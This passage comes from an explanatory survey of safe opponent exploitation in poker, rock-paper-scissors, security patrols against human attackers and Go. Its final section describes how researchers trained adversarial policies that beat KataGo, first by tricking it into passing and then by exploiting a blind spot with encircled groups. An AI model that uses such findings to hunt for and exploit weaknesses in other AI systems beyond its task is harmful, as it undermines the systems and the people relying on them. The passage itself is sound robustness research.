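where u(σ, model) is what it earns against the model. The second term is v − ε because the free part of the opponent does as much damage as it can. Any other strategy with an exploitability of at most ε earns at least v − ε against that free part. If it also earned more than σ against the model, it would earn more overall, and σ would not be an equilibrium strategy. So no strategy that is equally safe or safer earns more against the model.

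For the rock-paper-scissors player above, the results are:

| Chance that the opponent follows the model | Rock, paper, scissors | Earned if the model is right | Largest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

Below 2/3, the free part can play enough paper and scissors to bring the opponent's overall mix back to a third of each, so there is nothing to exploit. Above 2/3, it can't offset all the extra rock. The strategy with an exploitability of 0.1 appears only at exactly 2/3, where many strategies tie. In poker the trade-off is more gradual, and Johanson and colleagues found that giving up a little profit against the model often reduced exploitability greatly.

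They computed a restricted Nash response to each of the seven programs, choosing p so that the response's exploitability in the simplified game was close to 100. The table gives winnings per hand for four of these responses, first against the target program and then averaged over all eight programs, including CFR5.

| Target | CFR5, from target | Best response, from target | Best response, average | Restricted Nash response, from target | Restricted Nash response, average |
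|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |

The restricted response to S1239 slightly outperformed the supposed best response because both are best only in the simplified game, not in full poker. The worst result of any restricted response was a loss of 45 per hand, to CFR5. Sensitivity to small changes in the opponent also largely disappeared. Against S1239, the restricted response to S1399 won only 6 less than the one designed for S1239.

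CFR5 averaged 56 over the same eight programs, within the range of the restricted responses. An agent that doesn't know whom it faces therefore gains little by committing to one restricted response, and needs a way to pick the right one during the match. Johanson and colleagues gave four restricted responses to UCB1, an algorithm that favours whichever option has earned the most so far while still trying the others. In 1,000-hand matches against two unfamiliar competition programs, UCB1 with these responses won more than CFR5. It did poorly when choosing among four best responses.

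Using a single p also means trusting every part of the model equally, although an agent may have seen thousands of opening bets and only a few responses to a late raise. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling later let this probability vary between decisions, according to how much data supports the model at each.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent using restricted Nash response takes some risk from the first hand. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, asked whether an agent can exploit an opponent and still guarantee itself at least the value of the game over a series of rounds. Their method keeps a running total of the agent's winnings above that value that come from the opponent's mistakes. In each round, the agent may use a strategy whose exploitability is no higher than this total.

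Suppose that players of rock-paper-scissors may also forfeit a round and lose 1, whatever the other player does. An agent that chooses uniformly among rock, paper and scissors earns 0 on average against each ordinary move and 1 against a forfeit. After one forfeit, it can risk that gain by playing paper for a round. If the opponent plays scissors, the agent loses 1 and is back at 0, the average that equilibrium play guaranteed from the start.

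The total includes only gains from the opponent's mistakes, not gains from luck. Suppose an agent plays uniformly at random in the first of two rounds and, if it wins, plays paper in the second. It wins the first round a third of the time, and an opponent who knows the plan then plays scissors. The agent averages 0 in the first round and −1/3 in the second, which is worse than the 0 it would average by playing uniformly in both. Ganzfried and Sandholm therefore measure earnings in expectation, which removes the effect of the agent's own random choices.

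This protects the agent from an opponent who plays badly on purpose to mislead the model and then switches, because the opponent can win back at most what its earlier mistakes gave away. The drawback is that the agent never gets to exploit many weaknesses. The player who chooses rock half the time loses nothing on average against uniform play, so the agent's total stays at 0 and it must keep playing uniformly. In poker, some mistakes, such as folding the best possible hand, do lose money against equilibrium play.

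The method also needs an equilibrium strategy, or at least the value of the game, and it recomputes a strategy for the whole game after every round. Jeary and Turrini (2023) note in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that it has worked in small games, where researchers usually know an equilibrium beforehand. They extend it to agents that start with only an approximate equilibrium, as the best programs for large poker games do.

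### Exploiting opponents in large games

Programs that play large games usually compute a blueprint in advance, which is a rough strategy for the whole game. During play, they refine it by searching only the part of the game they have reached. Restricted Nash response does not fit this approach well, because every change to the opponent model requires solving the whole game again.

Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, addressed this in 2022 with safe exploitation search. Their program uses the opponent model only to estimate which private cards the opponent is likely to hold on reaching the current position, and assumes perfect play from then on. For each possible holding, it calculates how much a new strategy would reduce the opponent's best achievable result, compared with its value under the blueprint. It then looks for the strategy that maximises

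α × (average reduction, weighted by the estimated probabilities) + (1 − α) × (smallest reduction for any holding).

With α = 0 this is an ordinary safe search, and raising α puts more trust in the model.

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the added risk. The new strategy's exploitability exceeds that of the best strategy obtainable by changing only the searched parts of the game by at most

2Δ / (1 − (2τ + 1)α),

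as long as the denominator is positive. Δ measures how far the blueprint's values are from those of that best strategy, and τ is the largest relative difference between the estimated card probabilities and those of an equilibrium opponent. At α = 0 the limit is 2Δ. At α = 0.3 and τ = 0.5 it is 5Δ, and once τ reaches about 1.17 there is no limit at all. The guarantee is therefore weakest against opponents who seem far from equilibrium, who are also the most profitable to exploit.

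The tests used two simplified poker games, Leduc Hold'em and the larger Flop Hold'em. In one comparison with a slightly inaccurate opponent model, setting α to 0.3 raised average winnings by about a fifth over α = 0 and left exploitability almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues also adapted restricted Nash response to search. With full trust in the same model, this version was 33 times as exploitable as the safe search and lost heavily to the opponent it was meant to exploit. Safe exploitation search with full trust was less than twice as exploitable as the safe search and still won, though by less than the safe search did.

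Liu and colleagues created these opponents by randomly altering an equilibrium strategy. None was a weak player, since even the most altered was about an eighth as far from equilibrium as random play. The gains may have been modest more because there was little to exploit than because of the method.

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, object that safe exploitation search may produce a strategy more exploitable than the blueprint it started from. They also think that comparing every strategy with an exact equilibrium is too strict, since nobody can compute one for a large game. They instead propose adaptation safety, which allows an agent to adapt in any way that leaves its new strategy no more exploitable than its blueprint.

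One example is a flawed blueprint strategy for rock-paper-scissors that plays rock a quarter of the time, paper half and scissors a quarter. Its exploitability, the most it can lose per round on average, is 1/4, and it loses that much to an opponent who always plays scissors. Playing rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each is equally exploitable but wins 1/4 per round against that opponent. In every 12 rounds, the agent could instead play rock 7 times, paper once and scissors 4 times on average, which would win 1/2 per round with the same exploitability.

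The program OX-Search maximises the same weighted average as safe exploitation search, under the condition that no holding may become more valuable to the opponent than it was under the blueprint. This condition removes the need to choose α. In both poker games OX-Search was less exploitable than its blueprint, and errors in the opponent model hardly changed its exploitability. In Flop Hold'em it also won more than safe exploitation search and the search version of restricted Nash response. In Leduc Hold'em it did about as well as safe exploitation search, while restricted Nash response won more as long as the model was nearly correct. Adaptation safety is measured relative to the blueprint, so an agent whose blueprint can lose heavily may lose just as heavily after adapting.

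Both search methods ignore the model's predictions of the opponent's later moves. Milec and colleagues use a tiny game of Battleships to show how much this can lower the score. Each player hides a one-square ship on a two-by-two board, and the opponent always shoots at the top-left square last, so hiding the ship there wins every game. An earlier method used the model for the first few moves and assumed perfect play afterwards. It scored 0.25, the value of the game, when it looked one or two opposing moves ahead, and found the winning square only when it looked three ahead.

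Adapting Beyond Depth-limit starts from the modified game of restricted Nash response, in which the opponent either follows a model of its play or plays freely. The method searches a few moves ahead, then lets each player choose from a short list of complete strategies for the rest of the game. Where the opponent follows the model, the model's strategy replaces the opponent's list. The program estimates the payoff of each pair of strategies by playing out sample games. In a small Battleships game, the method won every time, even when it looked only one move ahead.

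Against four deliberately flawed Leduc players, the method won 2.3, 5, 4.2 and 5 per game, compared with 1, 5, 1 and 3 for the earlier method. Against 1,000 random strategies it won only slightly more, 2.54 to 2.48. It also found the opponent's blind spot in a five-by-five game of Battleships with more than 10^50 possible histories. Its weakness is that it works from a short list of strategies. In Leduc, Milec and colleagues allowed only one very passive and one very aggressive strategy, and the method could not recover an unexploitable strategy from them even when set to ignore the opponent model.

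### When the model never becomes accurate

All these methods take an opponent model as given. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls a modelling method consistent if its model approaches the opponent's true strategy as the number of rounds grows. He shows that Bayesian Best Response, one of the most successful methods in poker experiments, is not consistent even in the easiest case, a single opponent who never changes strategy.

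Before the match, Bayesian Best Response draws a small sample of strategies the opponent might be using. During play, it weights each one by how well it explains the opponent's moves so far and best-responds to the weighted average. If all the sampled strategies play rock at most half the time, no weighted average of them can match an opponent who plays it 80 per cent of the time.

A good set of samples does not solve the problem. Ganzfried's second example is an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, and three samples that play rock, paper and scissors with these probabilities:

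- 0.2, 0.4, 0.4
- 0.6, 0.3, 0.1
- 0.2, 0.3, 0.5

Weighted equally, the samples average to the opponent's true strategy, but the weights do not stay equal. After 300 rounds in which the opponent has played each move 100 times, the first sample has over 99.8 per cent of the weight, because it fits slightly better than the third. The agent's best response to that sample is to play scissors every round. This loses nothing to the actual opponent, but it makes the agent as exploitable as possible, and more data strengthens its false model.

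Ganzfried's alternative searches all possible opponent strategies for the most probable one, given the agent's prior assumptions and everything it has seen. In poker, a player who folds doesn't show their cards, so the calculation has to allow for every hand that could have led to the fold. Ganzfried turns this into an optimisation problem in which any local optimum is also the overall optimum, so a program can solve it efficiently.

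He tested it in two-player Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck, against 100 randomly generated opponents for 3,000 hands each. By the end, his method earned 0.573 per hand, almost as much as a best response to the opponents' true strategies, which earned 0.576. Bayesian Best Response earned 0.557, and the equilibrium strategy that did best against each opponent earned 0.173. In this small game, inconsistency therefore reduced earnings by only about 0.02 per hand, while not exploiting the opponent at all reduced them by 0.4. A larger game has many more possible strategies, so a small sample of them is less likely to include one close to the opponent's.

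Consistency also depends on conditions that exploitation can undermine. The agent must keep reaching every situation where it wants to predict the opponent, but a best response may avoid some of them forever. The opponent must keep its strategy fixed, but few do in repeated rock-paper-scissors, where each player can adapt to the other.

### Forty-three rock-paper-scissors programs

Around 2000, the poker researcher Darse Billings ran two competitions for programs that play 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each other. He added some deliberately weak programs so that choosing moves uniformly at random, which can't average better than 0, would not win. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) turned 43 of the programs into a test for learning agents in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. One program always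 plays rock, another follows the digits of pi, and another plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's last move. The stronger programs search for patterns in the moves played so far.

Iocaine Powder, which won the first competition, predicts the opponent's next move in several ways, for example from the opponent's most frequent move or from what the opponent did after similar sequences. An opponent might anticipate a prediction, or anticipate that the program will expect this. Iocaine Powder therefore derives six strategies from each prediction, for different levels of second-guessing, and plays whichever would have scored best so far. Greenberg, which won the second competition, adds more advanced predictions.

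Lanctot and colleagues use two measures. An agent's population return is its average score over a 1,000-round match against a randomly chosen member of the population. Its within-population exploitability is its average loss to the member that does best against it. The agent's overall score is its population return minus its within-population exploitability.

| Agent | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Overall score |
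|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Biopic | 196.4 | 36.7 | 159.7 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Contextual regret minimiser | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Phasenbott | 232.3 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| Uniform play | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |

Greenberg, Iocaine Powder, Biopic and Phasenbott are competition programs, and the other four are agents that Lanctot and colleagues tested. Uniform play has a true exploitability of 0, so the 9.3 is due to chance. The second measure matters because a program with a high return can still be exploitable. Phasenbott has the third-highest return of the competition programs listed but loses badly to one of the others.

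Many standard reinforcement-learning agents that trained only against another of their kind were easy to exploit, and the best agent trained this way barely outscored uniform play. An agent that trained against the population averaged 220. When Lanctot and colleagues kept ten programs out of its training, it averaged 120 to 130 against those ten, so roughly half of its advantage carried over to unfamiliar opponents.

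PopRL combines both kinds of training. In some matches it faces a random member of the population, and in the others a second learning agent of the same kind, which looks for its weaknesses. Lanctot and colleagues took this idea partly from restricted Nash response. PopRL almost matched Iocaine Powder, but it had trained on the same 43 programs it faced in the test. The contextual regret minimiser had not trained on them. It chooses between simple rules, such as copying the opponent's last move or playing what beats it, according to how well each has worked in the current match.

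Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, had no special training for the game either. Lanctot and colleagues showed it the moves so far and asked it to predict the opponent's next one, and their program played the move that would beat the prediction. The 70-billion-parameter version had an overall score of 155, while the 400-million-parameter version scored −213. The larger model evidently picked up patterns in its opponents' play from the match history alone.

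However, its within-population exploitability of 46 is misleadingly low, because this measure covers only opponents in the population. The program always played the reply to the model's most likely prediction, so an opponent with a copy of the model and the prompt could predict every move and win all 1,000 rounds. None of the 43 programs could do that. Lanctot and colleagues also trained new agents to beat each competition program, and these won 420 per match on average, while the strongest opponent in the population won 316.

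### How language models and people play

People can beat a predictable opponent without having a copy of it, but they need to notice the pattern. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium: Bounded Rationality of LLMs and Humans in Strategic Decision-making*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six language models the same rock-paper-scissors tasks that people had done in an earlier experiment. The models, from 2024 and early 2025, were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

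In this version, a win with rock pays the winner 4 and the loser 0, any other win pays 3 and 1, and a tie pays 2 each. The equilibrium is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Both people and models instead chose the three moves about equally often. Against such a player, someone who always played rock would average 2.33 per round, while the player would average 1.67. The even split is weak evidence of poor reasoning, though, because the instructions gave the models only the order of the payoffs, and they had to learn the amounts from the results of each round.

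The tests against two simple programs are more informative. After a win or a loss, each program follows a fixed rule 80 per cent of the time, and after a tie it chooses at random. The first program's rule is to repeat its move after a win and switch to the move that beats its last one after a loss. The second's is to repeat its move after a loss and switch to the move that its last one beats after a win. A player who knew the rule could finish a 50-round match against either program about 30 wins ahead on average.

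On average, people beat the first program by 2.0 wins and the second by 6.4. The models beat the first by 4.5 but lost to the second by 6.4. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the second program on average, by 0.7 wins, while DeepSeek-R1 lost to it by 20. Each model played each program only three times, so each model's results are less reliable than the averages across models.

One habit may explain both results. After a loss, the models tended to switch to the move that their last one would have beaten. Suppose a model plays scissors, loses to rock, and switches to paper. The first program usually repeats rock, so the model wins. The second usually switches to scissors, so the model loses again. The model then switches to rock, the program switches to paper, and the model keeps losing. The models could therefore have beaten the first program without working out its rule.

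Zheng and colleagues found that people repeated winning moves over 20 percentage points more often when they faced the second program, while the models barely adjusted. In Zhang and Sarkar's 2026 experiments with other games, newer models still had trouble reading an opponent's play.

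## Security patrols: modelling the human attacker or bounding the loss

Airport police have few attacks to learn from, whereas a poker program can watch an opponent for thousands of hands before it relies on a model of that opponent. An attacker can also study the patrols before choosing a target. Some researchers predict the attacker's errors, while others only limit the damage those errors can do to the defender.

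### Patrols that an attacker can watch

In a security game, a defender with more targets than guards commits to a random patrol that covers target i with probability xi. The attacker knows these probabilities, but not where the guards will be on a given day, and attacks one target. The expected payoffs from an attack on target i are

Ud(i) = xi·Rd(i) + (1 − xi)·Pd(i) for the defender, and

Ua(i) = xi·Pa(i) + (1 − xi)·Ra(i) for the attacker,

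where R is a player's reward for success at that target and P the penalty for failure.

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) responds. Committing first can be an advantage. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the leader gets a payoff of 2 if both players move at the same time. If the leader first announces that it will play each of its two actions with equal probability, it gets 3.5, because the follower then prefers a reply that is better for the leader.

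In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program that plans patrols this way. According to *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the police used it for ten years and saw a significant increase in gun and drug seizures, but attacks were too rare to show whether it prevented any. Fare evasion on the Los Angeles subway is common enough for a proper comparison, and in a 21-day trial in 2013, game-theoretic patrols caught significantly more evaders than the usual patrols did. An earlier version of these patrols had failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept pulling officers off their schedules, so the designers had to allow for the defender's errors too.

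ARMOR assumed a perfectly rational attacker. The following game, with one guard and two gates, shows the danger of that assumption.

| | Attacker, if guarded | Attacker, if unguarded | Defender, if guarded | Defender, if unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate A | −5 | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| Gate B | −5 | 5 | 2 | −10 |

If the guard is at Gate A with probability x, an attack on A is worth 5 − 10x to the attacker and an attack on B is worth 10x − 5. The defender would much rather face an attack on A. The best patrol against a perfect attacker therefore guards A as often as possible without making B the better target, which is half the time. Both gates are then worth 0 to the attacker. The standard solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses the target the defender prefers, here A, so the defender's expected payoff is 0.

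The usual defence of this assumption is that the defender can break the tie by guarding A slightly less, say 49 per cent of the time. A perfect attacker then chooses A, and the defender gets −0.04. But B is worth only 0.2 less than A to the attacker, a difference few people would notice, and if the attacker picks B by mistake, the defender gets −3.88.

### Three ways to hedge

COBRA, which Pita and colleagues introduced in the same 2010 paper, protects against every near-optimal choice. It picks the patrol that achieves

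max over x of [ min of Ud(i) over all targets i with Ua(i) ≥ Ua(best) − ε ],

where Ua(best) is the attacker's highest expected payoff. At ε = 0 this is the standard solution, and if ε is large enough to include every target, it is the maximin strategy. COBRA can also allow for attackers who have seen few patrols and partly assume that the defender is choosing uniformly at random. It then calculates the attacker's choice from a perceived strategy, which gives weight α to uniform play and 1 − α to the real patrol.

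BRQR, short for "best response to quantal response", uses a model of the attacker instead. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, assume that the attacker follows quantal response and attacks target i with probability qi(x). BRQR looks for the patrol that maximises

Σ qi(x)·Ud(i).

The attacker observes the patrol before choosing, so level-k reasoning about what the defender might do has no role here.

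MATCH does without a model of how likely each error is. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, require that any mistake by the attacker cost the defender at most β times what it costs the attacker. If γ is the payoff the defender counts on, MATCH maximises γ subject to γ ≤ Ud(best) and, for every other target j that the guards might leave open,

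γ − Ud(j) ≤ β·(Ua(best) − Ua(j)).

Here "best" means the attacker's best target. Setting β to 0 gives the same worst-case guarantee as the maximin strategy, and a very large β gives the standard solution.

The table below compares the plans for the two-gate game. Its last column gives the defender's average payoff against a quantal attacker with λ = 0.76, which Yang and colleagues estimated from people's choices.

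| Plan | Time at Gate A | Payoff if A is the target | Payoff if B is the target | Average against the quantal attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect attacker | 50% | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| COBRA, ε = 2.5 | 37.5% | −0.5 | −2.5 | −0.76 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 38.9% | −0.44 | −2.67 | −0.79 |
| BRQR, λ = 0.76 | 35.7% | −0.57 | −2.28 | −0.75 |
| Maximin | 25% | −1 | −1 | −1 |

BRQR is bound to come first in the last column because the attacker there behaves exactly as BRQR's model predicts. All three hedges move the guard from A to B and score about half a point less against a perfect attacker. Their patrols can differ much more when there are more targets, so researchers used experiments to compare them.

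### Tests against people

The experiments used a game modelled on the airport's eight terminals. Three guards protect eight doors, and a player who sees the rewards and penalties chooses one door to open. In most of the tests, the player also sees the probability that each door is guarded. The researchers paid players partly according to their results.

Pita and colleagues first tested COBRA on students. In the game where small errors by the attacker could hurt the defender most, players saw the exact probabilities on screen. The patrol designed for a perfect attacker averaged −2.19, while a version of COBRA that assumed players would partly disregard the probabilities averaged −0.33. In another game, where errors did less harm, the patrol designed for a perfect attacker beat every alternative. Another game was zero-sum, so the defender didn't need protection against near-optimal choices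 by the attacker.

COBRA's weakness is its sharp cutoff. In one of Yang and colleagues' games, attackers gained only 1 for succeeding at one door and lost 10 if caught there. COBRA treated the door as too unattractive to matter and guarded it at most 5 per cent of the time, but about 10 per cent of players chose it. BRQR uses quantal response, which gives every target some chance of attack. In seven games with at least 80 players each, BRQR with λ at 0.55 did significantly better than COBRA in five, with no clear difference in the other two. It also beat the purely cautious maximin patrol in all seven.

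Seven games are a small sample. Pita and colleagues then compared MATCH with BRQR on 104 payoff tables, with 363 people playing 8,823 games in all. They chose 100 of the tables so that the two patrols ranged from nearly identical to very different. MATCH did significantly better on 44 tables and significantly worse on six. The other 54 showed no significant difference, although the samples of 25 to 42 players may have been too small to detect some real differences.

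BRQR lost to MATCH because of its model of the players' choices, not just a poor value of λ. Pita and colleagues re-estimated λ for 15 of the settings that MATCH had won and got values from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value learned in one game was a poor guide to another. Even with a separate λ for each setting, BRQR beat MATCH in none of the 15 and lost in eight. Its predictions still did not fit the players' choices in any of the 15 settings. MATCH used β = 1 throughout, without tuning.

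### A better model of the attacker

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the random choice of quantal response but changed what the attacker is trying to maximise. Calculating an expected payoff means multiplying probabilities by rewards and penalties, and people may use a simpler rule. Their model gives each target a score

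Ŝ(i) = w1·xi + w2·Ra(i) + w3·Pa(i)

and makes the probability of an attack on it proportional to exp(Ŝ(i)). From 33 people's choices in ten games, they estimated the weights as −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. SU-BRQR is the algorithm that finds the best patrol against this attacker.

Suppose one door has a reward of 8, a penalty of −3 and a guard 59 per cent of the time. A second has a reward of 1, a penalty of −10 and a guard 5 per cent of the time. The first has an expected payoff of 1.51 and the second only 0.45, so under plain quantal response with λ = 0.76, people should choose the second less than half as often as the first. The new scores are −3.30 for the first and −1.62 for the second, so people should choose the second more than five times as often. Such an attacker prefers lightly guarded doors even when there is little to gain, much like the players who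 had exposed COBRA's cutoff.

On the 100 payoff tables from the MATCH study, the new model fitted people's choices in 51 per cent of games, while plain quantal response fitted them in 8 per cent. Pita and colleagues' own test had found a fit for quantal response in 17 per cent. A fit here means only that a statistical test did not reject the model, so even the new model clearly failed in about half the games. Adding the defender's rewards and penalties to the new model's score lowered its share to 44 per cent.

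The improvement reversed the earlier result. Nguyen and colleagues ran experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games, using 22 payoff tables in each comparison. The results table counts only statistically significant differences.

| Players and game | SU-BRQR better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
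| Online workers, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They were somewhat more rational than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 against 0.77, but still far from perfectly rational. SU-BRQR, using weights learned from online workers, did better against the experts than the patrol designed for a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 games, and significantly better in 19. Its lead over MATCH was smaller.

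The value of modelling in these results depended on the quality of the model, since a poor model lost to MATCH and a better one won. The two approaches can also be combined. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the new scores in place of expected payoffs and used the same model to choose β, SU-BRQR was significantly better in only five games and worse in three. Most of SU-BRQR's advantage had come from knowing how people judge targets, and a robust method could use that knowledge too.

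In the game with 24 targets, learning new weights from 388 choices also improved SU-BRQR's record, from eight wins and three losses to eleven wins and one loss. An airport cannot collect data on that many attacks, so it would have to use weights learned from people playing for small sums online. The experiment with the experts suggests that such weights still help, but less. A defender with no relevant data has more reason to use MATCH, which requires only a choice of β and an estimate of the attacker's payoffs.

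### Patrols against poachers

Poachers strike often enough to leave a record of their attacks. Rangers in Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park remove more than a thousand snares a year, although at one point only 60 rangers were patrolling almost 4,000 square kilometres. Perrault and colleagues describe PAWS, a system that predicts where poachers will set snares and plans patrols accordingly. Its first versions scored each square kilometre by a weighted sum of features such as animal density and slope, much as SU-BRQR scores doors.

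This worked only partly on real data. Rangers find poaching in very few places, and they can miss poaching that is there. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) reports that up to 99.6 per cent of records in such data sets show no poaching. Later versions of PAWS therefore combined several classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories). Each learned from a different part of the data, which left out "no poaching" records from places patrolled less than a certain amount. All records of snares were kept, because they are reliable however short the patrol.

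In the first field test, rangers in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda went to two rarely patrolled areas that the model had marked as dangerous. In a month they found three sets of snares, more than in 91 per cent of earlier months. Xu and colleagues consider this inconclusive because there was no control group. A second test covered 27 areas over eight months, and rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked where the model predicted high risk as where it predicted low risk. Xu and colleagues then ran larger tests in Murchison Falls and in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, where rangers removed over 1,000 snares in one month.

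The tests are good evidence that rangers can use a model to decide where to look. But they measured snares found, not whether poaching declined, and none of them compared a patrol based on a behavioural model with a robust one. Poachers' behaviour can also change. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (Gurumurthy, Yu and colleagues, 2018) reports that rangers in China found 22 snares in two days in October 2017 by following a model's predictions. Over the next few months they found only seven in 34 patrol shifts. The rangers attributed the drop mainly to tougher government policy on poaching, a change that the model could not have learned from its older data.

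Xu and colleagues moved towards combining prediction with caution by estimating how uncertain each prediction was and accounting for that when planning patrols. On historical data, this increased snare detections by an average of 30 per cent.

### Newer models and the problem of ties

*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) combines the two approaches more fully. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators, to learn the whole range of poaching patterns that might follow from a given terrain and patrol history. The planner then assumes that the true distribution of attacks, τ, lies within a set distance ρ of the learned one, p, and solves

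max over patrols π of [ min over τ within distance ρ of p of the defender's expected payoff ].

The worst such distribution gives each attack pattern z a probability proportional to p(z)·exp(−γ·U(π, z)), where U is the defender's payoff. When γ is 0, the planner uses the model unchanged, and larger values make the patterns that most harm the defender more likely. Like restricted Nash response in poker, the method lets the opponent deviate from the model in the most damaging way, but only to a limited extent.

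The tests used simulated data and records from Murchison Falls, and measured regret, the gap between a patrol's result and the best possible result against the actual attacks. Average regret was 62 to 74 per cent lower for the robust patrols than for patrols planned as if the diffusion model were correct. A simpler robust method, which was not guaranteed to find the best mix of patrols, did considerably worse, so the quality of the calculation mattered too. The diffusion model itself predicted poaching only slightly better than a linear regression, with an average squared error of 23.5 against 24.4. Performance fell when γ was too high, because the planner then prepared for attacks that had little to do with the data. No rangers have tested these patrols in the field.

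The US Coast Guard has used quantal response to plan port patrols. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) apply it to computer networks, where a defender places decoys to trap intruders. They trace much of the weakness of plans that assume a perfect attacker to ties between targets. In the two-gate game, the defender expects a payoff of 0 but gets −2 if the attacker splits evenly between the tied gates. In general, a defender who assumes a perfect attacker expects the best payoff among the tied targets, but gets the average of those payoffs against a quantal attacker.

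In the main simulated network, which had 16 possible targets, the perfect-attacker plan left five targets tied. The defender's predicted payoff was −76.92, but the actual payoff against quantal attackers was about −77.4 at every λ tested. With an older system for scoring the same security flaws, nine targets tied, and the payoff was about −80 instead of the predicted −63.1. Across four versions of the game, planning for a quantal attacker did better than planning for a perfect one in all 144 combinations of assumed and actual λ, even when the two values differed by a factor of 100.

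In the main network the gains were only 0.03 to 0.49 points. The paper also reports gains of 46 to 175 per cent, but these come from separate tests in which the payoff scale changed between settings, so they are hard to interpret. All the attackers were simulated, and Rahman and colleagues did not run MATCH for comparison.

Some tests used attackers who break the quantal model's assumptions. An unadjusted plan designed for λ = 2 beat the perfect-attacker plan by up to 1.08 points against an attacker who chose the most harmful of several near-optimal targets. It did worse than the perfect-attacker plan, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against level-1 attackers and those who chose the best target except for random slips. In a smaller network with eight targets, the most dangerous quantal attacker was a moderately confused one. The best possible plan earned −51.19 against an attacker with λ = 0.5, compared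 with −48.94 against a perfect attacker and −47.34 against a nearly random one.

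## Go: superhuman programs that lose to weak-looking play

Planners of security patrols worry about attackers who choose badly, whereas designers of Go programs have had trouble with some opponents who win with moves that look like mistakes.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an exact equilibrium strategy would be safe against any opponents, however strangely they play. But the game has about 10^172 possible positions, and nobody can compute such a strategy.

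KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then looks ahead, using the same network to predict both players' moves. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

### Training an adversary

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal weights. The adversary played only against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random play and would have lost every game against the full program, so it trained first against an early, weaker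 version. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one that searched more.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this rule. It led KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, and it won 99.9 per cent of games. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it would not pass while passing could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, so they repeated the training, which produced a completely different strategy.

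The second adversary won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search. Against the unpatched program, it won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 82 per cent at a million visits and 72 per cent at ten million, though these figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

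If both players play each colour equally often, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the value of the game is 0. A program that loses 97.3 per cent of its games averages −0.946, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1.

### The position that KataGo misjudges

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large closed loop of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, and meanwhile surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo could save the loop by capturing the small group inside, which amateurs find easy, but it fails to do so. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the whole loop.

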